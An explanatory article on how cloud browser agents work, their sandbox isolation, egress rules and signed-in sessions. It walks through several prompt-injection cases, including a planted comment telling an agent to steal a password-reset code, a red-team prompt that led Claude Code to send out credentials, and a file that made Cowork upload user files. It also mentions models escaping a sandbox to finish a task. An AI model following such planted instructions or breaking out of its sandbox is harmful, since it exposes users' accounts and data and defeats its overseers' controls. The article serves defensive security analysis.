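# Cloud browser agents: sandbox design and account-wide permissions

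## What a cloud browser agent is and how it works

A cloud browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser on a remote computer run by the agent's provider. The user describes an outcome in ordinary language (a booked table, a set of reconciled invoices), and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and fills in forms until it finishes the task or cannot continue. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all offered such agents, and most could also access the user's email, calendar and files.

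The agent's browser runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems the software inside it can reach, so a mistake there should not affect the user's own laptop. But the user has often signed that browser in to real accounts, and a utility company or an employer's accounting system will treat the agent's actions as the account holder's own. Most of the argument about these products concerns what the agent can do in those accounts. How much it may do without asking depends on permissions, many of which apply to every task in the user's account with the agent service.

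### The loop

The products differ in detail but share a basic loop. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its current cloud browser, includes parcel tracking as a sample task. This is a good example to follow because it requires both the user's mailbox and a courier's website.

1. The user types the request. The provider's controlling software, which engineers usually call a harness, passes it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
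2. The model produces a short structured message that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case a search of the mailbox for a dispatch notice. The harness runs the search and returns the text of the email.
3. The model now has the tracking number, and its next message names the browser and the courier's site. The remote browser loads the page, and the harness sends it to the model as extracted text or as a screenshot.
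4. The model chooses an action on that page, such as a click on the search box or the typing of the number, and the browser carries it out.
5. The harness sends back the page as it now looks, and the model chooses again. This goes on until the model produces an answer, or until the task needs something from the user: a sign-in, a missing detail, an approval.

Text suits long documents, while a screenshot shows what a person would see, including buttons. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and has since withdrawn, had separate browsers for text and screenshots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the model switching between them within a single task. The screenshots helped the agent aim the mouse. They also helped it change course after an error, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page last revised in about August 2026. A version of that page from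 about June gave the usual length of a task as 5 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for the loop to repeat many times.

The model never interacts with a website directly. It produces text that describes an action, and ordinary software then carries out the action or blocks it. The provider can use this software to enforce rules regardless of what the model produces.

This design has a weakness because the model receives the user's request, the email and the courier's page in one running record, and nothing in the record's format forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the rest only as information. Providers train their models to make this distinction, but they do not claim that the training always works.

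### Where the parts run

| Part | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the request and the pages, chooses the next action | The provider's servers |
| Controlling software | Passes messages between the model and its tools, applies settings, asks the user for approval | The provider's servers |
| Browser | Loads pages, clicks, types, keeps cookies | A remote computer in the provider's cloud |
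| Code terminal | Runs commands and programs, works on files | A remote computer in the provider's cloud |
| Connected apps | Hold the user's mail, files and calendar | The servers of whichever company runs the app |
| Phone or laptop | Shows the conversation and a view of the browser | With the user |

In ChatGPT agent, the browser and the terminal shared one virtual computer, so the model could download a file, edit it with a terminal command and open the result in the browser. One of its builders, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, compared this to an ordinary computer, where all applications share a file system. Google's Gemini Spark agent appears to be set up a little differently. According to Google's undated help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, there are separate buttons for deleting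 the remote browser's saved data and the saved data of the computer that runs code.

The agent can also use connected apps, which let it send a request through a programming interface and get data back without viewing or clicking on a page. OpenAI advises users to prefer connected apps wherever they support the task, and ChatGPT may use them unprompted. Connected apps now allow more than they used to. In July 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT agent read data through connectors, as it then called connected apps, but the user had to sign in through the agent's browser before the agent could act on one of those services. By 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* had announced a connection to Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT update calendar events itself.

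An agent can reach the same account through its browser or through a connected app, so disconnecting the app may not end its access. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, a help page from early 2026 for an older agent, Google warned that if a user asked the agent to do something in Gmail through the live browser, it might do it even with the Gmail app disconnected.

### The provider's cloud and the user's own browser

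An agent can also work in a browser on the user's own machine, and both OpenAI and Google offer this alongside the cloud version. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how to install a Chrome extension and approve its permissions. OpenAI extended support to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi on 31 August 2026, and its desktop app also has a built-in browser. Google's Spark can control desktop Chrome.

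The largest difference is in cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a browser and the main way they recognise a visitor who has already signed in. An agent in the user's own browser starts with all of the user's cookies. Google says that in local Chrome, Spark can access every site the user can, including signed-in ones, and with permission can also use logins from Chrome's password manager. A cloud browser starts without any of the user's cookies. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or existing sign-ins on the user's device.

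That advantage shrinks as the user signs in to sites through the cloud browser, because each session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from 26 August 2026, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and then found both sessions available on a Mac. The sessions are tied to the ChatGPT account, so any device on that account can use them.

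A local task needs the device to stay awake, while a cloud task continues after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone, pausing only when it needs an answer, a sign-in or a confirmation. Local tasks can still involve the cloud. If the user shuts the computer during one, Google's Spark may finish it in a new remote browser. That browser doesn't have the user's Chrome sessions, so the task may stop at a sign-in page until the user takes over. In OpenAI's local mode, messages and task context may end up in the cloud, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

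A local agent works on the user's own machine, where the user can watch it, but a cloud agent's user has to open a remote browser to see what it is doing. Google puts an icon at the top of the task that opens this browser, and OpenAI supplies a link on request. Both let the user take control. Users may not always look, however. Spark can run 15 tasks at once, some of them on a schedule, and Google warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

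The provider can also view the agent's screenshots. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept them until the user deleted the conversation, and for up to 90 days afterwards. A limited number of staff and outside service providers could view them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve the models, though users could opt out of model improvement. The agent took no screenshots while the user had control, so they did not capture passwords the user typed during that time.

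Website owners can often tell a cloud browser from one running at home, and some block its automated traffic even though the same page opens normally at home. Security measures kept the MacStories reviewer from signing in to some sites, and on another the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out.

### Prompt injection, origins and least privilege

In a prompt injection, text or images in the content an agent reads lead it to follow instructions from someone other than its user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails, then find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted a comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a malicious site.

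In that example, the agent already has the mailbox open and a way to send data elsewhere, so the attacker supplies only the instruction. The attacker has no access to the account and never breaks out of the sandbox. Besides web comments, such instructions can be planted in content such as emails, documents and multimedia, according to Google, which also notes that the user may be unable to see what the agent can.

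Browsers have long defended against a related problem with the same-origin policy, which generally prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading data from another. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (the protocol, such as HTTPS), its host (the name of the server) and its port (a numbered channel on that server). For example, the policy stops a script on a dubious shop's page in one tab from reading a bank statement in another.

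But the policy only governs code inside pages. A person at the keyboard can still read the statement and type its figures into the shop's order form, and a browser agent can do the same. Text from the bank's page enters the model's running record, and the model's next action can send it to the shop without any script crossing an origin. Google says that Spark keeps its browsing to the sites and actions relevant to the task, partly to protect data on unrelated sites. That would restore some of the separation, to the extent that the software judges relevance correctly.

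Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs. The parcel task needs one email and one tracking page. If the agent also has the whole mailbox, a file store and a logged-in session with the user's insurer, a planted instruction could lead it to misuse any of that access. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps the task requires, log out when done, and avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." In effect, this asks users to apply least privilege themselves for every task, which is a lot to expect of people who bought the product to save effort.

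### From Operator to the agents of late 2026

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes it as a way for ChatGPT to fill out forms and place orders in a cloud-based browser. Operator could use websites but could not write a detailed report, while OpenAI's deep research tool could analyse sources but could not interact with pages or reach material behind a login. Many of the requests users brought to Operator were better suited to deep research, and on 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged the two as ChatGPT agent, with a terminal and connectors. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that the new agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and would reach more users.

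It is unclear exactly when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent. The help page still listed it as available in about June 2026, but by about mid-August described it as "no longer available." OpenAI's release notes for June to October have no entry for the withdrawal. Subscribers noticed the change before they were notified. In a thread on the company's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, the original poster, Bradleycooper, reported that the option had vanished from the tools menu. Support first treated this as a fault and suggested workarounds, which then stopped working for one user after another. One subscriber wrote that the option had been missing for more than a month, while another had still been able to access it the day before, so OpenAI seems to have withdrawn it in stages.

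Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, arrived on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced it as an agent for long tasks across apps and files, built with technology from the company's coding agent, Codex. The same day, OpenAI announced that its standalone browser, Atlas, would stop working on 9 August.

According to the July version of OpenAI's help page, Work's cloud browser was limited to public pages. It did not accept credentials, use a password manager or complete payments, and it stopped when a site required a sign-in. This was a step back for people who had relied on the old agent. One of them complained in the forum thread that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required authentication.

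The restriction lasted nearly seven weeks, until OpenAI added sign-in for its Plus and Pro plans on 25 August 2026. Users enter their credentials in a form that passes them to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The MacStories reviewer tried it the next day and could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. The reviewer had more success on an iPhone, but thought the idea was better than its implementation.

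As Google described it in early 2026, Gemini Agent was an experimental feature for adults in the United States with a Google AI Ultra subscription. It worked in a live remote browser that the user could take over, and it could repeat a task on a schedule. Gemini Spark, which followed in May 2026, can also start a task when something happens, such as a flight delay. It can work in the user's local Chrome and run code on a remote computer. Google offers Spark wherever its Gemini apps are available except in the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

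Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes the Muse Secure VM, a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Developers can rent something similar for their own agents through OpenAI's Agents API, which opened in public beta on 10 September and provides hosted sandboxes and a managed harness. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes*, the Latvian edition of its developer release notes, lists some of the harness's tasks, including recovering after failures and compacting a running record that has grown too long.

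On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works from a separate cloud computer with a browser and can use over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. The user can open that computer at any time to see what the agent is doing. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, and during that time it has read-only access to the owner's apps.

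## What the cloud sandbox protects and what it does not

The sandbox around a cloud browser agent can separate the agent from the user's device, the provider's internal systems, and the network, and can separate customers from one another. Different mechanisms enforce each separation, and a product can be strong on one and weak on another, so readers learn little from the statement that an agent "runs in a sandbox".

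### The four boundaries

Running the agent's browser in the cloud separates it from the user's device. If a web page exploits a flaw in that browser, the attacker gains access to a machine in a data centre and not the user's laptop. Security companies sold remote browsers to employers for this reason years before browser agents existed. The protection applies only while the work stays remote. An agent in the user's local Chrome doesn't have it, and Google also lets someone who has set up Spark on a Mac direct it from another device to act on that Mac. Files can also reach the user's device. If the agent returns a document from a malicious site, the user will probably open it there.

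The next two boundaries matter because a provider runs agents for many customers on the same machines, and any of those agents may run unreviewed code. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, considers a sandbox secure if an untrusted user or a rogue model can run in it without compromising the host machine or neighboring sandboxes. This definition covers both the provider and its other customers, since an attacker who controls the host can usually reach both, but it leaves out the accounts the agent has signed in to.

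When Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code, it does so on Anthropic's servers. According to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, its engineers aimed to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and to protect customers from each other. Most of the work before launch was traditional security, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. Developers who rent remote browsers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) through its AgentCore Browser service have a similar job. They assign each browser a role that defines which AWS resources it can reach, according to AWS's undated guide, *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*.

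A provider can isolate a browser agent completely from other customers, but it has to let some traffic out because the agent needs a network to work. The protection at the network boundary therefore depends on the rule that decides which traffic can leave.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Every program on a Linux machine uses system calls to request memory, file access and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main isolation technologies differ in which kernel handles those calls, and so in what an attacker has to break to escape the sandbox.

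A container is an ordinary group of processes that the kernel restricts to its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. A filter called seccomp can also block system calls that the program does not need. Containers start quickly and add little overhead. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may gain control of the host and every container on it.

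gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, answers most of the container's system calls itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker must therefore break gVisor first and then find another flaw in the little that remains within reach. The price is slower performance on work that makes many system calls, and some software doesn't run on it at all. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that claude.ai runs.

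gVisor can also separate several agents that belong to one person. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up three different agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, with the models behind them and the chat server they shared in sandboxes as well. This keeps each agent's files and processes apart. The agents still exchange messages through the chat server, however, and a prompt injection needs nothing more than text.

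A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware, which a program called a hypervisor provides with help from the processor. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a virtual device, such as the disk or network card. Traditional virtual machines imitate many devices and start slowly. A microVM imitates as few as possible, so it starts faster and leaves less to attack. The best-known system for running microVMs is Firecracker, which AWS developed and released as open source. *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (Dotson, 2026) reported in July that Perplexity, the AI search company, chose Firecracker for SPACE, the sandbox platform under its Computer agent.

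So a virtual machine generally isolates better than gVisor, and gVisor better than a plain container. It is less clear how much this ranking matters in practice. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp were all dependable, and the part that failed was a network proxy the company had written itself. This is one company's account of the incidents it chose to publish. In the same article, Anthropic mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but does not say what kind of sandbox it was or how they got out.

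Anthropic uses three containment patterns, and it chooses among them partly by how well the user can supervise.

- claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It has no access to the user's own files, so it can do little damage, and there is also a good deal it can't do.
- Claude Code, a coding agent on the developer's own machine, at first relied on the developer to approve commands, file changes and network access. Developers came to approve nearly everything, so Anthropic added a sandbox at the level of the operating system that blocks the network by default.
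- Claude Cowork does office work on the user's desktop. Anthropic does not expect these users to judge a shell command, so Cowork got a full virtual machine, which can see only the folders the user selects. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

Only claude.ai is a cloud system, but Cowork's history is also relevant to cloud agents. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the user could not talk to the agent. Anthropic then moved the agent's controlling loop outside the machine and left code execution inside. Cloud browser agents have a similar split between harness and browser, so the agent acts inside the sandbox while its instructions come from outside.

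### State that outlasts the task

A sandbox can also separate one task from the next, if the provider destroys it in between. Google's statements about whether Spark works this way appear to conflict. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, published in May, Kurian (2026), the chief executive of Google Cloud, told enterprise customers that every Spark task "executes in a fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM", so that data never overlaps between sessions. But according to Google's undated help page for consumers, Spark saves browser data, including sign-in cookies, for future sessions, and the remote computer for running code also saves its data.

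Kurian was describing Spark in Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells to companies, while the help page covers the Gemini app that individuals subscribe to. His promise therefore does not necessarily apply to individual subscribers.

Both statements could still be true of a single product, because a provider can copy the cookies out of a virtual machine, destroy the machine, and load the cookies into a new one. For example, AWS's *Session management* describes each browser session as running in its own microVM, which AWS shuts down and wipes afterwards. But AWS's *Using browser profiles* explains how a developer can sign in to a website once, save the cookies and local storage (other data that websites keep in the browser) to a profile, and start a new session that is already signed in. AWS added this feature in February 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles*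 (2026) promotes it as a way for customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day to cut the set-up time of each from minutes to tens of seconds.

It is unclear whether Google does the same. The consumer help page does not mention whether a task starts on a fresh machine, and Kurian does not mention saved cookies. The difference in editions is therefore certain, but an additional difference in layers is only plausible.

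Persistence matters because the data saved after a task may include an attacker's work. Google warns that a malicious instruction could lead Spark to install compromised software that keeps leaking data, and it recommends deleting the saved browser data and code files. A machine that started from nothing would discard such software automatically. Anthropic has the same concern about saved memory and workspaces, since an injection stored there comes back each time the agent starts. Turning Spark off also deletes both kinds of saved data, but it leaves any files Spark created or changed as they are and doesn't undo anything Spark did on a website.

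Consumer Spark saves the user's sign-in automatically, though Google may clear the browser data on the user's behalf. AWS's AgentCore keeps the sign-in only if the developer explicitly saves it, and changes in one session don't reach others that are already running. A session ends after 15 minutes unless the developer sets a longer limit, up to 8 hours. AWS warns that profiles may contain authentication cookies and advises developers to restrict who can use them. This design is sensible for a business with an engineer to make these choices, but most people who ask an agent to book a table don't have an engineer and would find it tiresome to sign in every time.

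Perplexity needed its sandboxes to handle jobs that last for hours or days. *Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, reports that the company destroys each sandbox and its contents when the task finishes. For longer jobs, rolling snapshots let the agent pause, resume, or branch into several sandboxes at once, so its context carries over from one sandbox to the next. NVIDIA's design guide for companies, *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits*, provides for sandboxes that last days or weeks, with files and agent state intact. When a product announcement calls a sandbox "ephemeral", that may therefore be true of the machine but not of the user's data.

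### Egress control

Egress control limits where software in the sandbox may send data. Because it is enforced outside the model, it works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes strict limits on the agent's terminal when it launched in July 2025. The terminal could make only GET requests, which fetch something from a server, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used official government data, and their accompanying information. It could not make POST requests, which programs usually use to submit data. Because the address in a GET request can also carry some information out, much of the protection came from restricting what the terminal could fetch. OpenAI said at the time that it might revisit these limits.

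The network limits applied to the terminal, while the agent's visual browser could open most websites, type into them and submit forms. OpenAI blocked the browser from certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activity, and otherwise relied on training, automated monitors and the user's supervision. The browser needed this broad access because tasks such as booking a table require submitting forms. But it also gave data more ways to leave than the terminal did, and its protections were weaker. The product's strictest rule on outbound traffic covered the terminal, the tool that could most easily do without the open web.

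OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker could not use a planted instruction to extract stored information about the user. This measure is cruder than an egress rule but harder to implement incorrectly.

The best evidence for egress control comes from an exercise in February 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a buried instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. This result is for one prompt and is not a general failure rate. But any defence in the model would struggle with this attack, because the instruction really did come from the user and there was nothing anomalous to detect. Blocking the outgoing request, or keeping the credentials outside the files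 Claude could read, would have stopped the theft however the model interpreted the prompt.

An egress rule can also let data out while working as designed. Anthropic's main example involved Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, but the same mechanism could work in a cloud sandbox. Cowork's virtual machine could send traffic to domains on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own API because Cowork cannot function without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic using the attacker's key. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the traffic through because the destination was approved. The user's files reached the attacker's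 account without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine.

Anthropic concluded that it had misunderstood its own list of approved domains. It had treated approval as permission to contact a domain, but approval in effect lets the agent use every function available there. At this domain, one function was uploading files to any Anthropic account whose key the sender held. Many harmless-looking entries on such a list carry a similar risk. File-sharing sites, code repositories and webmail services, for example, all let users move data from one account to another.

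The fix was a new proxy that checks whose access a request uses as well as where it is going. It passes only requests that carry the token Cowork's virtual machine received for that session, so it rejects requests that use a key that arrived in a file. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request when it reaches Anthropic's servers.

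This is a good repair, but Anthropic was unusually well placed to make it because it ran both ends of the connection. It issued the token and knew every function its interface offered. An agent provider doesn't know a courier's or a bank's website that well, and a browser agent may visit dozens of sites it has not visited before. Kurian describes a different approach for enterprise Spark, in which all traffic passes through a gateway that applies the company's data loss prevention policies. Such software inspects outgoing data, whatever its destination, for material the company has marked as confidential. It can help against bulk leaks, but only if someone has defined what confidential material looks like.

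### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

If the agent's credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it. Browser Use, a company that runs large numbers of browser agents for developers, gives each agent a microVM with no credentials. Every outbound call passes through a separate control system, which holds the keys. AWS now supplies the microVMs, but Browser Use still keeps the keys separate from the agents.

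Perplexity's SPACE follows the same principle. According to *Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents*, services on the host machine add a limited token to a request when the agent needs it, and the agent never sees the underlying key. The host also controls outbound traffic, so code that took over the virtual machine would still be subject to the same network rules. *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Perplexity released its sandbox as open source on 15 October 2026. Outside engineers can now check the design, which most providers of consumer agents don't allow.

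Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is harder for AgentCore Browser and the consumer browser agents. A programmed request can receive its key as it leaves the sandbox, but staying signed in to a website normally requires the browser itself to hold the cookie. Once a developer loads a saved profile, the sandbox contains working access to the account. AWS lets developers reduce what else the sandbox holds. Its *Using browser enterprise policies* explains how to set policies that apply to every session and that no session can override, and the sample file turns off the password manager and autofill for addresses and card numbers.

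Keeping a key out of the agent's reach prevents an attacker from copying it and using it later. The agent can still use the access on an attacker's instructions, because the arrangement is designed to let it act without holding the key.

### A perfect sandbox with the mailbox open

Even if no code escapes the sandbox, no other customer can see into it, and the egress rule works as intended, an agent signed in to the user's email can still read a message containing a planted instruction and follow it.

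The agent can now delete messages, email the user's contacts in the user's name, and read anything in the mailbox, including password-reset codes. None of this crosses the sandbox boundary, because the mail provider's servers carry out these actions in response to requests from a valid logged-in session.

A tighter egress rule would not solve the problem, because even the strictest rule that still permits the task must allow the mail service, which can send data to any address in the world. Anthropic's fix for the Cowork incident would not help either. In that incident the request was identifiable because it carried the attacker's key, but here every request carries the user's own session. To block the harmful message, a rule would have to examine its recipient and contents and determine whether the user wanted to send it. Data loss software might detect an outgoing card number, but it is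 unlikely to detect a polite but damaging letter to an employer.

Deletion is even harder for an egress rule to stop, because it doesn't require sending any data out. NVIDIA acknowledges this about its own design, which has two profiles. One handles company data and tightly limits outside communication, and the other browses the public web and contains no private data. Both profiles make theft harder, but neither prevents destructive changes or mistakes by the model.

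The table applies the same test to each boundary, and to the use of a fresh machine for every task.

| Boundary | Harm it stops | Harm it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user's device | A hostile page takes over the laptop or reads its files | Misuse of online accounts; a bad file that the user brings home and opens |
| One customer and another | One customer's agent reads another's files or cookies | Harm to the customer whose agent it is |
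| Agent and provider's systems | Code in the sandbox reaches internal services and keys | Misuse of services the provider has given the agent on purpose |
| Agent and network | Data goes to a destination that is not on the list | Data leaves through an approved service; deletions and purchases on approved sites |
| One task and the next | Malicious software survives on the machine | Changes already made in an account; bad data that the provider saves and restores |

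Public statements about these products can obscure the fact that the sandbox does not protect the mailbox, although a sandbox engineer could fairly object that this is not the sandbox's job and nobody promised it was. In May, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, looked for an account of how Spark would handle prompt injection. The best he could find was Kurian's paragraph about temporary virtual machines, the gateway and encrypted credentials. Willison hoped that Google had made all this "bullet-proof", given how much sensitive data people would soon entrust to it. But even a bullet-proof virtual machine would leave the mailbox as exposed as before. Of the measures in that paragraph, only the gateway could help protect the mailbox's contents, and only when the stolen data looks like something it has a rule for.

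The sandbox still keeps the attack from spreading to the photographs on the mailbox owner's laptop or to another customer's mailbox. For many people, though, the email account matters more than the laptop, because whoever controls it can reset the passwords of most of their other accounts. Read-only access to the mail would stop the agent from sending or deleting anything, and Kurian says that enterprise Spark needs explicit approval before it sends an email. Both measures limit what the agent may do with the user's authority. Even with good virtual machines, a provider has to build these limits into the harness or get them from the mail service.

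## Signed-in sessions and the authority they carry

A website or app can recognise an account holder by a password, a session cookie or an access token, and each gives an agent a different amount of authority. Providers' public assurances about signing in focus on the password, which they keep from the model, but most of a browser agent's authority on a website comes from the session cookie.

### Passwords, cookies and tokens

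A password starts a session. Anyone who knows it can sign in from any device, but many sites also require them to pass a second check, such as entering a code sent to the user's phone. The password works until the user changes it. Because people reuse passwords, a stolen one may also open other accounts. Some sites require the password again before a serious change, such as a new recovery address.

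Once the user signs in, the website typically generates a long random value, stores it in the browser as a cookie and links it to the account. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, so the user does not have to type the password for each page. Whoever presents the cookie can generally do whatever the account holder can do, except where the site asks for the password again. The site sets how long the cookie stays valid, which may be minutes at a bank and months on a social network.

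Signing out normally ends the session on the website's server, while deleting the cookie only removes one browser's copy. The difference rarely matters to a person with a single laptop, but a stolen copy may keep working after the user deletes the original.

An access token gives a program limited access to an account. When a user connects an app to ChatGPT, the service behind the app shows a consent screen listing the requested permissions, called scopes, such as reading files or a calendar. Most services use the OAuth standard for this. If the user agrees, the service issues a token that works only within those scopes, so an agent can't use a token for reading a calendar to delete a file.

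OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, describes how the company handles these tokens. It stores an encrypted refresh token and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens as needed. It keeps each access token in memory during a request and discards it almost immediately afterwards. The model receives neither kind of token, so an attacker has less chance of extracting one through prompt injection. OpenAI typically revokes and deletes the stored credentials when someone turns the app off or the user loses permission to the underlying data.

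Each access token is short-lived, but the refresh token lets OpenAI obtain another whenever it needs one, so the connection lasts until it expires or someone ends it. Wide scopes can also make a token nearly as powerful as a session cookie. For example, an agent that can read, send and delete mail through a connected app has most of the control over the mailbox that a signed-in browser session would give it.

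| Credential | What it permits | How long it works | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Signing in, often with a second check; confirming sensitive changes | Until the user changes it | Change it |
| Session cookie | Almost anything the account holder can do on that site | Until the site's time limit or a sign-out | Sign out, or end the session in the site's security settings |
| Access token | Actions within the scopes the user approved | Often minutes or hours, with renewal through a refresh token | Disconnect the app, or withdraw its access at the service |

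This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice and prefer connected apps. But many errands involve a utility company, an insurer or a government office that may not offer one, and the agent then needs a cookie.

### How the agents sign in

When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a supported sign-in page, the agent pauses while a separate model checks the request, and where the user's details would go, for signs of phishing. OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for this check. The check is useful because the agent chose the page, and a user who gets a sign-in request on their phone an hour after describing a task may not know which site it is for. ChatGPT also shows the user the website's address and a preview of the form, and lets them inspect the live page before they continue.

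The user then fills in the secure form, which keeps the username and password from the main model, and adds a security code if the site requires one. The form also works with password managers. OpenAI says it does not store the username or password or use them in training. The website sets its cookie in the remote browser, and the agent resumes the task. The user can end the saved session before it expires by clearing the browser's data for that site or for all sites.

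According to the July 2026 version of the help page, the cloud browser could save cookies, but OpenAI did not yet let it sign in to any site. Those cookies might hold a language preference or the contents of a shopping basket. Since 25 August, saved cookies can also give the browser access to the user's insurance account.

The form works best on simple sites. The MacStories reviewer used it without trouble on a site with a plain username and password. On other sites, the browser prompted the reviewer to take over manually, but the controls were frozen or the login panel did not appear.

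When Google's Spark reaches a sign-in page, it asks the user to confirm the use of "Sign in with Google" if the site offers it, and otherwise asks the user to take control. The user opens the remote browser, types the password into the website's own page, and clicks a button to return control. Google tells users to do this instead of putting sign-in or payment details in the task thread.

"Sign in with Google" needs no separate password for the website. Google verifies the user's identity, and the website then starts a session. This is convenient, but it lets one Google account open sessions on many sites. Without the confirmation, a hostile page that had misled the agent might be able to get it signed in to sites the task never involved.

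OpenAI and Google both keep the password from the model, and both leave a session cookie in the remote browser. With OpenAI, the user relies partly on a preview and a phishing check. With Google, the user takes over the browser, sees the real page and has to judge it. In local Chrome, the agent can use saved logins, but the password manager does not share the passwords with it, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The user can withdraw the agent's permission to use these logins.

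Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December, OpenAI's dots can also use the user's saved logins in the cloud, once the user approves. With the password manager 1Password, the model does not see the password. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide the same day, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Approving a saved login takes less effort than typing a password, and probably less thought. After one approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Because dots are always on, a dot may stay signed in to several sites for long periods while its owner isn't paying attention.

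### What hiding the password leaves in place

The day after OpenAI added sign-in, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argued that the problem was the cookie left behind, not the password. The cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and it is stored on a computer the user can't see. This is right, and it follows from how cookies work rather than from a fault in OpenAI's form. A second factor protects the act of signing in, and after that the cookie usually stands for both checks.

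Hiding the password still prevents some misuse, although it doesn't limit what the agent can do in an ordinary session. The model can't repeat the password in a conversation or type it into a fake page during a later task, and nobody can extract it from the model's running record and try it on the user's other accounts. An attacker who has misled the agent also can't use the agent to get past a website that asks for the password again.

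An attacker who misleads the agent into using the account, as in the mailbox example, doesn't need to get the cookie out of the sandbox, because the browser attaches it automatically. The attacker would need to extract the cookie only if they wanted to use it from another computer.

The providers' other safeguards mostly address misuse of the account by the agent. Users can restrict which sites ChatGPT opens, and both OpenAI and Google have their agents ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act. These measures may stop a payment or an email, but they protect less against unwanted reading, because opening a medical bill on an approved site doesn't normally need confirmation. They also don't stop a thief from using a stolen cookie, since OpenAI's settings don't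 apply to the thief's browser. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI acknowledges its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk without removing it.

Many websites let account holders end sessions remotely, so Notebookcheck went too far when it told readers that they could not sign the agent out from the website and had to clear the cloud browser's data. ChatGPT itself offers remote sign-out, according to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, though not to people who sign in through an employer's system. If someone may have copied the cookie, ending the session from the website is safer than clearing the cloud browser's data. Clearing the data is still worthwhile, and it may be the only convenient option on a site without remote sign-out.

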